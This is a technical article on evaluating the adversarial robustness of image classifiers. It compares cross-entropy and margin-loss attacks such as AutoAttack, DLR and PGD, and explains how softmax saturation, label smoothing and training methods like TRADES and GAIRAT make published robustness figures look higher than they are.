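Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, train a network to turn each picture into a feature vector $g(x)$ that lies close to a fixed centre $\mu_y$ for its class. The centres all have the same length, 10 in their main experiments, and are as far apart as possible. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre. If its logits are minus the squared distances to the centres, a picture that lands exactly on its own centre gets a logit of 0 for the true class and

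$$-\lVert \mu_y - \mu_i \rVert^2 = -2 \cdot 10^2 \left(1 + \tfrac19\right) \approx -222$$

for each of the nine others. Tramèr, Carlini and co-authors, who attacked this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did find a largest logit near 0 and the rest near −200. That margin is about twice the 103.3 at which the whole cross-entropy gradient underflows in single precision.

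The softmax saturates. This pattern reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation, so they tried dividing the logits by a large constant, which had worked against that defence. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance $\lVert g(x) - \mu_i \rVert^2$ to each wrong class's centre in turn, which brought accuracy below 0.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

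If saturation had been the only problem, dividing by a suitable constant should have been enough. The geometry suggests a second problem. All nine wrong centres are equally far from a well-placed picture, so after division by a large constant, cross-entropy gives each of them a weight of about one ninth. Because the ten centres add up to zero, the average pull is directly away from $\mu_y$ and not towards any particular class. The features have to travel 10 units in that direction to reach a boundary, but only about 7.5 if they move towards a single wrong centre. This explanation is a guess, and the paper doesn't give the constant, so a badly chosen one could also explain the 18%.

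The starting figure of 24% is also a problem, because it may not come from a cross-entropy attack. It is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues report for a 32-layer network under an attack they designed, which doesn't use cross-entropy. If the 24% comes from that result, plain cross-entropy may have left accuracy much higher, as it did on the 110-layer network that Croce and Hein tested. Dividing the logits would then have lowered accuracy by far more than six points. Saturation may well account for most of the 89-point gap, but probably not all of it.

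The attack that Pang and colleagues designed explains why they reported 31.4% and not something near 89%. They knew that cross-entropy suited their network badly, so they had PGD maximise the training loss, $\tfrac12\lVert g(x)-\mu_y\rVert^2$. (Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence had no adaptive evaluation, but the published paper does describe this one.) It was a large improvement and still not good enough. Because the centres have equal lengths, the logit margin over the runner-up class $r$ simplifies to

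$$m = 2\, g(x)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_r),$$

which doesn't contain the length of $g(x)$ as a separate term. The training loss does. Moving the features from $\mu_y$ to $2\mu_y$ raises the loss from 0 to 50 and doubles the margin, so the classifier becomes even more certain of the right answer. At the nearest boundary point the loss is only about 28. An attack that maximises this loss can therefore succeed at its task without getting any closer to an error.

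They also tried an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the input. Under this attack, the 32-layer network's accuracy was 57% with small batches of changes, 41% with larger ones and 37% with the largest, compared with 36% under ten steps of PGD. They took this convergence as a sign that nothing was masking the gradient. But both attacks were probably maximizing the same unsuitable loss, in which case they would converge on the same wrong figure.

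Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise to find out whether PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss could push accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein's results show that this ordinary margin loss was enough to do so for the deeper network. With steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and five restarts, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.54%. With cross-entropy and the same number of steps and restarts, accuracy stayed between 85.6% and 86.2%, whatever the step size.

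Adversarial training narrows the gap between the cross-entropy and DLR results but does not close it. On an adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis network, accuracy was 57.07% under the cross-entropy attack, 44.56% under untargeted DLR and 43.50% under targeted DLR. Changing the loss accounts for about 12.5 points of the total drop, and targeting for about one.

### A network that passed its masking checks

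The last row of the table covers the defence from *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, 2019), which adds layers that measure how far an image's features lie from a set of learned centres. The paper reports 64.25% accuracy on MNIST under its strongest attack, a ten-step method with momentum at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. The paper also tested the defence against 40-step PGD, but only at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

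Slightly more than half of this error came from a weak attack with a familiar kind of loss, since APGD with cross-entropy lowers the figure from 64.25% to 30.50%. APGD with the DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack each remove the remaining 30.50 points.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had looked for gradient masking, and their network passed every check:

- One-step attacks did no better than iterated ones.
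- Black-box attacks did no better than white-box ones.
- Larger perturbations succeeded more often.
- Accuracy stayed fairly high under random noise and under an attack that estimates slopes from trial changes.

The last check depends on the strength of the gradient-free attack. Their attack left accuracy at 70.92%, while Square Attack reduced it to 0% at the same $\varepsilon$.

It is unclear whether the softmax saturates on this network. With five restarts, six versions of PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy between 20.2% and 20.6%, although the largest step was 20 times the smallest. This would be consistent with a zero gradient on about a fifth of the pictures. Step size also made no difference on the neural level sets network. However, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues plotted the distribution of their network's gradients and concluded that numerical instability wasn't the reason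 for its robustness. Croce and Hein retrained the network, so the two groups may have examined slightly different gradients.

### What the columns can prove

The published figures were too high, since AutoAttack found images that the networks misclassify. The exact differences are slightly uncertain because some designers had tested on only part of the test set and Croce and Hein retrained a few networks, but neither of these could explain a discrepancy of 30 points.

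A large value of $C - A$ is consistent with underflow, a missing true-class entry, or an accurate gradient that points the wrong way. The accuracies alone don't distinguish these causes, and the evaluation gives no logit margins and no counts of zero gradients for most networks. Square Attack's results don't distinguish them either. It beat cross-entropy on the neural level sets network, where saturation is well established, and also on some networks trained with feature scattering, where the cause seems to be different.

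### Where cross-entropy wins

The order of the losses reverses on classifiers with a random component, where cross-entropy left a lower accuracy than DLR in all nine results, by between 0.6 and 5.4 points. Croce and Hein compared only untargeted attacks here. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to even out the randomness, and classified each finished picture five times. For the JEM networks below, they attacked the least random version without averaging and tested the resulting pictures on the other two versions. AutoAttack as a whole also gave a lower accuracy than published in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven.

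| Classifier, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy networks | 48.81 | 49.37 | – | 45.56 | 51.48 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 30.1 | 31.9 | – | 26.3 | 52.8 |
| ME-Net | 21.5 | 24.3 | – | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| JEM-10 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 63.07 | 9.92 | 47.6 |
| JEM-1 | 9.15 | 13.85 | 62.71 | 8.15 | 41.8 |
| JEM-0 | 7.19 | 12.63 | 66.48 | 6.36 | 19.8 |

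Their explanation is that an attack has to make a random classifier confidently wrong. If the randomness adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the logit margin $m$, the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is right half the time for a picture on the boundary, 16% of the time at a margin of $-\sigma$, and about 2% of the time at $-2\sigma$. An attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first misclassification, whereas DLR becomes constant once that class drops to third place and can leave the picture too close to the boundary.

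FAB's results support this explanation. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it stops at the decision boundary, where slight randomness can undo the attack. On the three JEM networks, accuracy stayed above 60% under FAB but fell to 12% or less under the cross-entropy attack.

The explanation works less well for the difference between cross-entropy and DLR. JEM-0 has so little randomness that Croce and Hein attacked it as if it were deterministic, yet it shows the largest difference, 5.4 points. The difference falls to 4.7 points on JEM-1 and 4.2 on JEM-10. If the need for confidence were the main reason, the difference should grow as the classifier becomes more random. Cross-entropy probably also suits the JEM networks better for some other reason. Whatever the reason, a tester should keep cross-entropy in the set of attacks and should never run only a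 margin loss on a randomised model.

### How researchers use AutoAttack now

In 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool of the main robustness benchmark, and *Adversarial Frontiers* called it the de facto standard. Researchers also use it outside work on defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak their training data, uses it to measure robustness on 1,024 images at several values of $\varepsilon$.

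Croce and colleagues set up the RobustBench benchmark in 2020. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves and accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and contain no optimisation loop. The gradient requirement is meant to exclude designs such as classifiers that round the input to a few levels. It needn't exclude a classifier with a saturated softmax, which still has useful gradients at its logits.

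AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. In 2020 the only leaderboard model it flagged was one with k-winners-take-all units. The warning wouldn't appear for the Max-Mahalanobis network, because the attack using the DLR loss had already made the network misclassify every picture. The leaderboard lists one AutoAttack figure per model and doesn't separate results by loss, so someone who wants to know whether the cross-entropy attack worked has to run AutoAttack again.

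The softmax of most leaderboard models is unlikely to saturate. Croce and colleagues compared the models' confidence with their accuracy and found that most of those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were underconfident, so their logits had to be scaled up to calibrate them. AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard therefore comes mainly from models in which saturation is unlikely.

Researchers can also submit their own attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to AutoAttack's. Bunzel lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%, which is its accuracy under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, its accuracy falls to 73.10% under APGD when the attacker replaces a troublesome operation with a smoother one while computing the gradient. That puts MeanSparse second, behind a model with 73.71%. MeanSparse also lost first place on RobustBench's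 CIFAR-100 list, where its accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

A common criticism of AutoAttack is that it tests a single $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Frontiers* presents evidence that such results are brittle. AttackBench instead scores attacks over the whole curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. It combines the results of many attacks into a curve of the lowest accuracy found at each $\varepsilon$, then scores each attack by the area between its own curve and the combined one (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025). This extends the idea of the shortfalls above to all values of $\varepsilon$.

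*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises the losses, arguing on theoretical grounds that attacks overestimate robustness when they maximise a stand-in for misclassification. Its attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack's estimates without restarts or an adaptive step size. Bunzel objects that the leaderboard leaves out how much less accurate robust models are on unmodified pictures. The robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on these than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and papers rarely mention this. Talluri lists further objections, including the reliance on one measure of distance at a time, but also writes that AutoAttack exposed errors of more than 10 points "in most cases", when it did so in 13 of 49.

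Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, reduced the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's. That difference is small for well-behaved models, since sampling 2,500 of 10,000 images already gives a standard error of nearly a point at 60% accuracy. Shortening the evaluation is riskier for a new defence, because FAB can be the strongest of the four attacks, as it was on the neural level sets network and the one by Mustafa and co-authors.

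## When the losses disagree but the gradient is not zero

Saturation explains why cross-entropy failed on the neural level sets network. In AutoAttack's results, a cross-entropy attack also left accuracy 21 to 40 percentage points higher than targeted DLR did on five other networks. Four of those five were trained on softened labels, which discourage large logits, so rounding is unlikely to explain the gap on those four.

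### A usable gradient that points the wrong way

The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted average of the directions towards all the wrong classes, and it may point away from the nearest boundary. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3, the runner-up 1, and eight other classes 0. The classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.65, and at a margin of 2 the rounding error is negligible. But the runner-up gets only 25% of the weight, and the rest goes to the eight other classes, which are further away. Multiplying all the logits by 3 would raise the runner-up's share to 72%.

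Training can also flatten or distort the loss close to each image, so that the gradient there is a poor guide to nearby misclassified inputs. Flatness alone doesn't slow PGD down, because PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, but distortion hurts the attack when those signs don't lead toward misclassified inputs. A margin loss may then fail too, because the distortion is in the logits.

### Label smoothing

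An ordinary training label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing with factor $\delta$ changes this to $1-\delta$ for the true class and $\delta/(K-1)$ for each of the wrong ones. The training loss is lowest when the softmax reproduces these values, which puts the true class's logit above every other by

$$\log\frac{(1-\delta)(K-1)}{\delta}.$$

For ten classes, the target's logit margin is 2.2 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.1 at $\delta = 0.75$, far too small to cause saturation. But a network that reaches this target gives all the wrong classes equal logits, so a cross-entropy attack gives equal weight to nine directions.

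*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) makes the case for smoothing as a defence. It argues that smoothing reduces the difference between the slopes of the logits, and that a one-step attack succeeds if

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

In a linear approximation, the $\varepsilon$ an attacker needs is the margin $z_y - z_j$ divided by the difference in slopes. A smaller difference in slopes would by itself force the attacker to make a larger change, but smoothing also shrinks the margin, so the attacker may need no larger an $\varepsilon$ than before.

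*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes from experiments that the robustness from label smoothing isn't real. Larger steps, more restarts and starting points further from the picture all reduced it greatly, sometimes to nothing. The paper doesn't explain this, but the result fits a loss whose gradient points an attack in poor directions mainly close to the picture.

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation based on a proposition about the derivatives of the training loss with respect to the logits. For class $i$, the derivative is $p_i - y_i$ with ordinary labels and $p_i - \hat y_i$ with smoothed labels $\hat y$. They state that the second is always smaller, so the network learns a smooth loss surface near the training data, which hides the directions an attacker needs.

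The proposition doesn't establish masking, and its inequality isn't generally true. For the true class, label smoothing raises the signed derivative from $p_y - 1$ to $p_y - 1 + \delta$. The inequality can also fail for absolute values. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.5$, the derivative is −0.01 with ordinary labels and 0.49 with smoothed ones.

A more basic problem is that these derivatives update the weights during training, whereas an attacker normally computes cross-entropy with the ordinary label. The derivative for the true class is then $-(1-p_y)$. This is −0.5 on a network that has learned its smoothed labels at $\delta = 0.5$, so the attacker's gradient at the logits is larger than on a confident network. Even a smaller gradient would leave PGD's steps unchanged. The claim that the loss surface becomes misleading therefore rests on the experiments.

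Those experiments are more convincing. Naseer and colleagues built a training method called Mask-AT to produce masking on purpose. For each picture, it does the following:

1. Add random noise of up to $\eta\varepsilon$ to each colour value.
2. Take one FGSM step.
3. Clip the result to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
4. Train on it with smoothed labels.

With $\eta = 6$ and no smoothing, PGD reduced the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network to 0%. Increasing $\delta$ to 0.75 and changing nothing else raised its accuracy under the same attack to about 75%.

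This training is unlikely to produce real robustness. With $\eta = 6$ and an FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$, two thirds of the colour values have noise greater than $2\varepsilon$ in magnitude, and these end up at the same limit whichever way the step goes. The network therefore trains mostly on random noise. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the single step with ten, as in ordinary adversarial training, most of the masking disappeared.

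They then tested larger networks with their own guided attack. It rescales the target network's logits using those of a second network that does not mask gradients, and steers the target's output towards the second network's. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The first two attacks ran for 100 steps and the guided attack for 50.

| Training method | $\delta$ | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner | Guided attack |
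|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | 0.75 | 93.4 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Feature scattering | 0.5 | 90.0 | 68.6 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 86.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

The last two rows show that heavy label smoothing alone doesn't mask the gradient. It seems to do so only when combined with a weak training attack. The first row helps to separate the two ways in which cross-entropy can fail. The Carlini-Wagner loss never spreads the attack over several classes, but it closes only 8 points of the 43-point gap between cross-entropy and the guided attack. Most of the masking on this network must therefore occur in the logits.

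The pattern is more extreme on CIFAR-100, where the feature scattering network kept 42.0% accuracy under cross-entropy, 24.6% under Carlini-Wagner and 1.1% under the guided attack. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have found a 17-point gap but still overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 23.5 points.

### Feature scattering and related defences

Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang (2019), creates its training pictures by pushing the network's internal features apart, without aiming at a wrong label, and then trains on them with smoothed labels. Three related methods from 2019 and 2020 also change how the training attack works:

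- Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, moves the pictures and their labels towards those of other examples.
- Bilateral adversarial training, by Wang and Zhang, perturbs the labels as well as the pictures.
- Sensible adversarial training, by Kim and Wang, stops perturbing a picture once its loss passes a threshold.

Croce and Hein attacked five networks trained in these ways. The table gives their robust accuracies in per cent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, all measured with APGD except those in the last column.

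| Network | Cross-entropy, one run | Cross-entropy, five runs | Untargeted DLR, five runs | Targeted DLR, nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 62.03 | 48.96 | 37.29 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 69.36 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Sensible | 56.64 | 54.80 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 34.22 |
| Bilateral, first network | 59.09 | 57.19 | 40.33 | 33.61 | 29.35 |
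| Bilateral, second network | 69.62 | 67.77 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 26.93 |

Four extra runs lowered the cross-entropy figures by only about two points, so unlucky starting points don't explain the gap. On the feature scattering network, changing the loss to DLR lowered the figure by 13 points, and targeting each class in turn lowered it by another 12.

Step size made a large difference here, which shows that the gradient was moving the images, unlike on the neural level sets network. Small steps produced weaker adversarial examples. On the first bilateral network, PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left 61.40% robust accuracy with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 38.23% with steps of $2\varepsilon$.

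The untargeted margin attack fell short partly because it moves the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the largest logit. This is a sensible choice on ordinary networks. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, raised $\varepsilon$ in small steps and recorded the class assigned to each newly misclassified image. On CIFAR-10, most images were assigned to the class that had been the runner-up before the attack. Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes' logits together, so their order is probably a weaker guide to which boundary is nearest. A targeted attack doesn't depend on that order, because it tries all nine wrong classes.

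The choice of margin loss matters here too. The Carlini-Wagner loss left about 64% accuracy on the second bilateral network, 27 points more than untargeted DLR. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that on networks like these, the true class's logit can dominate the margin's gradient and misdirect the attack. DLR gives that logit almost no weight when the second and third logits are nearly equal. This may be why DLR did so much better, though it wasn't designed for this purpose.

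### GAIRAT and logits that are too small

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image in the loss according to the number of PGD steps required to make the network misclassify it. Images that require fewer steps lie closer to a decision boundary and get larger weights.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a GAIRAT network by multiplying its logits by a constant, from 0.01 to 100, before the softmax. GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest with a constant of 10, while two comparison networks had their lowest accuracy with unchanged logits. The second comparison network used friendly adversarial training, which trains on the mildest perturbations that still fool the network. PGD-20 below is one run of 20 steps and PGD+ is five runs of 40, both with cross-entropy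 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

| Network | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |
| Adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |

With its original logits, GAIRAT looked about four points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD+, but its accuracy was almost three points lower under the best attack in the table.

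Hitaj and colleagues say that the larger logits restored the gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment. But Croce and Hein restored the gradient by dividing the logits. Multiplying them makes saturation worse, which probably explains why the attack became weaker on the other two networks. GAIRAT must have had the opposite problem, with logits that were too small.

GAIRAT's weighting is a plausible reason. Images far from a boundary normally end up with large margins, but GAIRAT gives them little influence, so training does little to push their logits apart. Hitaj and colleagues don't report the margins, so this is an inference. When the logits are close together, the runner-up has less influence on the cross-entropy gradient. If the true class's logit is 1, the runner-up's is 0.5 and the other eight are 0, the runner-up gets 17% of the gradient's weight on the wrong classes.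 Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 95%.

Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 small steps of PGD hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps would not have exposed the problem. They didn't run DLR or AutoAttack on this network, so its true accuracy under attack may be below 43.27%.

### ConjMask and robustness that depends on the loss

The largest recent disagreement between the two losses comes from March 2026. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, introduce a training method called ConjMask, which uses no adversarial examples. It starts from an ordinary trained network and selects pictures that the network gets wrong or classifies with a confidence below 0.2. It multiplies each colour value by the loss gradient at that point, after normalising both, and blends random noise into the places where the product is largest. The network then trains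 on the altered pictures. LogitReg, a later addition, penalises the variance of the logits,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(z_j - \bar z\right)^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is their mean. That version also penalises differences between the network's output on the altered picture and on a uniform grey one.

| Network, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | Clean | PGD-20 | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
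| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-18, with LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91 | 69.10 | 68.28 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0, with LogitReg | 81.18 | 48.48 | 21.89 | 28.36 |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49 | 39.19 | 29.49 | 13.96 |
| ViT-Tiny, with LogitReg | 71.24 | 43.15 | 14.59 | 15.91 |

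Zhang and colleagues call the robustness of the first network "objective-dependent". On their reading, ConjMask weakens the link between a picture and its cross-entropy gradient, and an attack with another loss exploits a different link. They present ConjMask as a test of their theory and don't claim it is a strong defence.

That description fits the attacks better than the network. The threat model limits how much the attacker may change the image, but the attacker chooses the loss. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.28%, and the 77.02% reflects a failure of cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a network trained with ConjMask has no mechanism that obscures gradients once deployed. Defensive distillation left no such mechanism either, apart from very large logits.

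The cause of the failure is unknown. The paper's main text reports no logit margins or count of zero gradients, and presents the two APGD attacks as separate stress tests, not as a full AutoAttack run. Some results look like saturation. On the ResNet-18, cross-entropy broke only about a tenth as many pictures as DLR did, whereas on well-behaved networks it breaks more than 80% as many. Cross-entropy also became much more effective with LogitReg, which shrinks the logits. But LogitReg changed the network too, since accuracy under DLR rose from 1.28% to 43.29%. This result is therefore no substitute for attacking the original network with smaller logits.

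Vanishing gradients could also affect the evidence for the theory. Zhang and colleagues measure the link between a picture and its gradient as the cosine of the angle between them, and find that it falls towards zero on correctly classified pictures during training. They say the size of the gradient can't cause this trend, because a cosine doesn't depend on size. However, their code adds a small constant to the cosine's denominator. If a gradient is much smaller than that constant, the measured value will be close to zero whatever the angle.

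The same caution applies to the LogitReg figures as to the first row. Zhang and colleagues compare LogitReg's 43.29% under DLR with 42.27% for TRADES. Cross-entropy is the stronger attack on the LogitReg network, so that network's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%, more than five points below the TRADES figure.

### Masking under TRADES

TRADES is a standard training method, and in Naseer and colleagues' tests it showed no masking. Under other settings it can. Its training loss is

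$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x), p(x')\right),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the probabilities on the attacked picture $x'$ differ from those on the original, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed. The accuracies below are in per cent.

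| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 21.28 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 18.85 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

A tester who used PGD-10 to choose between these networks would have picked the one that is about half as robust. Comparing losses wouldn't have helped, because cross-entropy and DLR agree to within 0.4 points on the unstable network. Only Square Attack exposed the masking.

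Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings and counted a run as unstable when PGD-10 left at least eight points more accuracy than Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability in all ten runs. Masking was also less common on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes.

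Li and colleagues' explanation is that the training attack increases the difference between two outputs while the weight updates reduce it. The network can lower its loss by making that particular attack fail, without becoming robust. In an unstable run, the network was sometimes more accurate on attacked training pictures than on the originals, which means the attack was helping it classify them. Some runs later recovered on their own. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the training pictures whenever a measure of masking passes a threshold.

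That measure is the stationarity condition, which Talluri's screening tool also uses. It rose sharply in the unstable runs because the attack was stopping at points where the gradient still indicated a large possible gain. If the softmax had saturated, the measure would have fallen towards zero instead.

### Rescaling the logits to find the cause

When a margin attack succeeds on images where a cross-entropy attack fails, the usual check is to divide the logits and rerun the cross-entropy attack. The tester can also try multiplying the logits by 3 and by 10. If dividing the logits closes the gap between the two attacks, the softmax was probably saturated. If multiplying them closes it, the cross-entropy attack was pushing toward too many classes at once.

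Rescaling the logits can make the result hard to interpret. Dividing them can fix the rounding error but worsen the gradient's direction, and multiplying them can saturate a softmax that was not saturated before.

The LO loss, which has the same direction as cross-entropy but doesn't saturate, avoids both problems. The tester first runs it at the original scale to detect rounding, and then multiplies the logits inside it by a factor $c$:

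$$\mathrm{LO}_c = \log \sum_{i \ne y} e^{c z_i} - c z_y .$$

Changing $c$ alters only the weights on the wrong classes. As $c$ grows, the gradient direction approaches that of the Carlini-Wagner loss, so the gap to a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same starting points and step sizes must eventually close. Accuracy under targeted DLR is therefore a better reference than accuracy under that attack.

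| What closes the gap to targeted DLR | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LO at the original scale, or cross-entropy with divided logits | rounding at the softmax | neural level sets |
| LO or cross-entropy with multiplied logits | weight spread over too many wrong classes | GAIRAT, probably |
| neither | a misleading loss surface, or the wrong target class | feature scattering, probably |

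The existing results allow a rough version of this test on feature scattering. With five runs each, APGD left accuracy at 62% with cross-entropy and about 52% with Carlini-Wagner, which is the limit of cross-entropy as the logits are scaled up. Targeted DLR left it at 37%. Putting all the weight on the runner-up class, as Carlini-Wagner does, therefore closes about 10 of the 25 points between cross-entropy and targeted DLR. On the other four networks in that group, it closes 2 to 5 points of gaps that range from 19 to 38. An intermediate scale might do better, but these results give no evidence that the scale of the logits is the main problem.

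For ConjMask, one run with LO on the published ResNet-18 would largely settle the question. If accuracy fell from 77% to near zero, rounding would be the cause. If accuracy stayed high, the cross-entropy gradient would point in the wrong direction even in exact arithmetic, which would be closer to the explanation Zhang and colleagues propose.

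## When margin attacks also overestimate robustness

A margin loss fixes gradient problems caused by the final softmax. But a margin attack is reliable only if the gradients of the logits help it find adversarial examples, and if the classifier's answer is wrong whenever another logit exceeds the true class's. If either condition fails, margin and cross-entropy attacks can agree closely while both greatly overestimate robustness. The right follow-up check depends on which condition failed and where.

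### One logit dominates the gradient

The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss is $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$, where $r$ is the runner-up class. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one of these two terms is much larger than the other. If the true class's term is larger for every colour value, it alone determines the signs, and PGD takes the same step it would take to lower $z_y$ alone.

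This does no harm for a very small step, because the combined gradient still gives the fastest way to close the gap. It can do harm over a longer step, because the larger slope may soon flatten. Suppose an attacker may change one colour value from 0 to anything between −1 and 1. As the value rises, the true class's logit falls at a rate of 2 between −0.25 and 0.25 and is flat elsewhere, while the runner-up's logit falls at a rate of 1 over the whole range.

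| Colour value | Change in $z_y$ | Change in $z_r$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.1 |
| −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.9 |

Starting from 0, a margin attack with small steps raises the value and gets stuck near 0.25, although an adversarial example exists at −1.

The margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues avoids this problem by splitting each run into two stages. The first stage uses only one term of the margin loss, raising the largest wrong-class logit in half of the restarts and lowering the true class's logit in the other half. The second stage uses the full margin loss. In the example, a run that starts by raising the largest wrong-class logit goes straight to −1 and succeeds.

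On 11 of 24 defended models, this attack lowered measured robust accuracy by more than one percentage point compared with the best single rival attack. Ma and colleagues link the imbalance to label smoothing and other causes.

Ordinary random restarts would also solve the example, since any start below −0.25 leads to −1, but they are less likely to help when thousands of colour values have to start in the right place. A tester can check for imbalance by comparing the sums of the absolute values of the entries in $\nabla_x z_y$ and $\nabla_x z_r$. If one sum is several times the other on many pictures, the decomposition attack is the next one to run.

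### Logit pairing and bumpy losses

In 2018, Kannan and co-authors proposed adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between a network's logits on a picture and on an attacked copy of it. They also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attacked pictures. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

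Kannan and co-authors reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing, against targeted attacks at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. Engstrom and co-authors reduced this to 0.6% under the same threat model by running PGD for many more steps. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found a bumpier surface than on an ordinary network. Mosbach and co-authors concluded that two related methods, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, only make it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples. They thought adversarial logit pairing might add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but less than Kannan and co-authors had claimed.

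Saturation is an unlikely explanation, because all three methods discourage large or widely differing logits. The bumps are in the logits themselves, so a margin attack optimizes over much the same surface as a cross-entropy attack.

On such a surface, a run tends to stop at a local peak near its starting point. Restarting helps by sampling more peaks, but a tester may need many restarts. If each run has a 1% chance of fooling the model on a given image, five runs will all fail 95% of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that to 5%.

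Larger steps can jump over the bumps, which is why Mosbach and co-authors warn that conclusions from PGD depend heavily on its settings. Running it for longer may achieve little. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from $\varepsilon/100$ to $2\varepsilon$. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small step sizes, which didn't give better results in the end.

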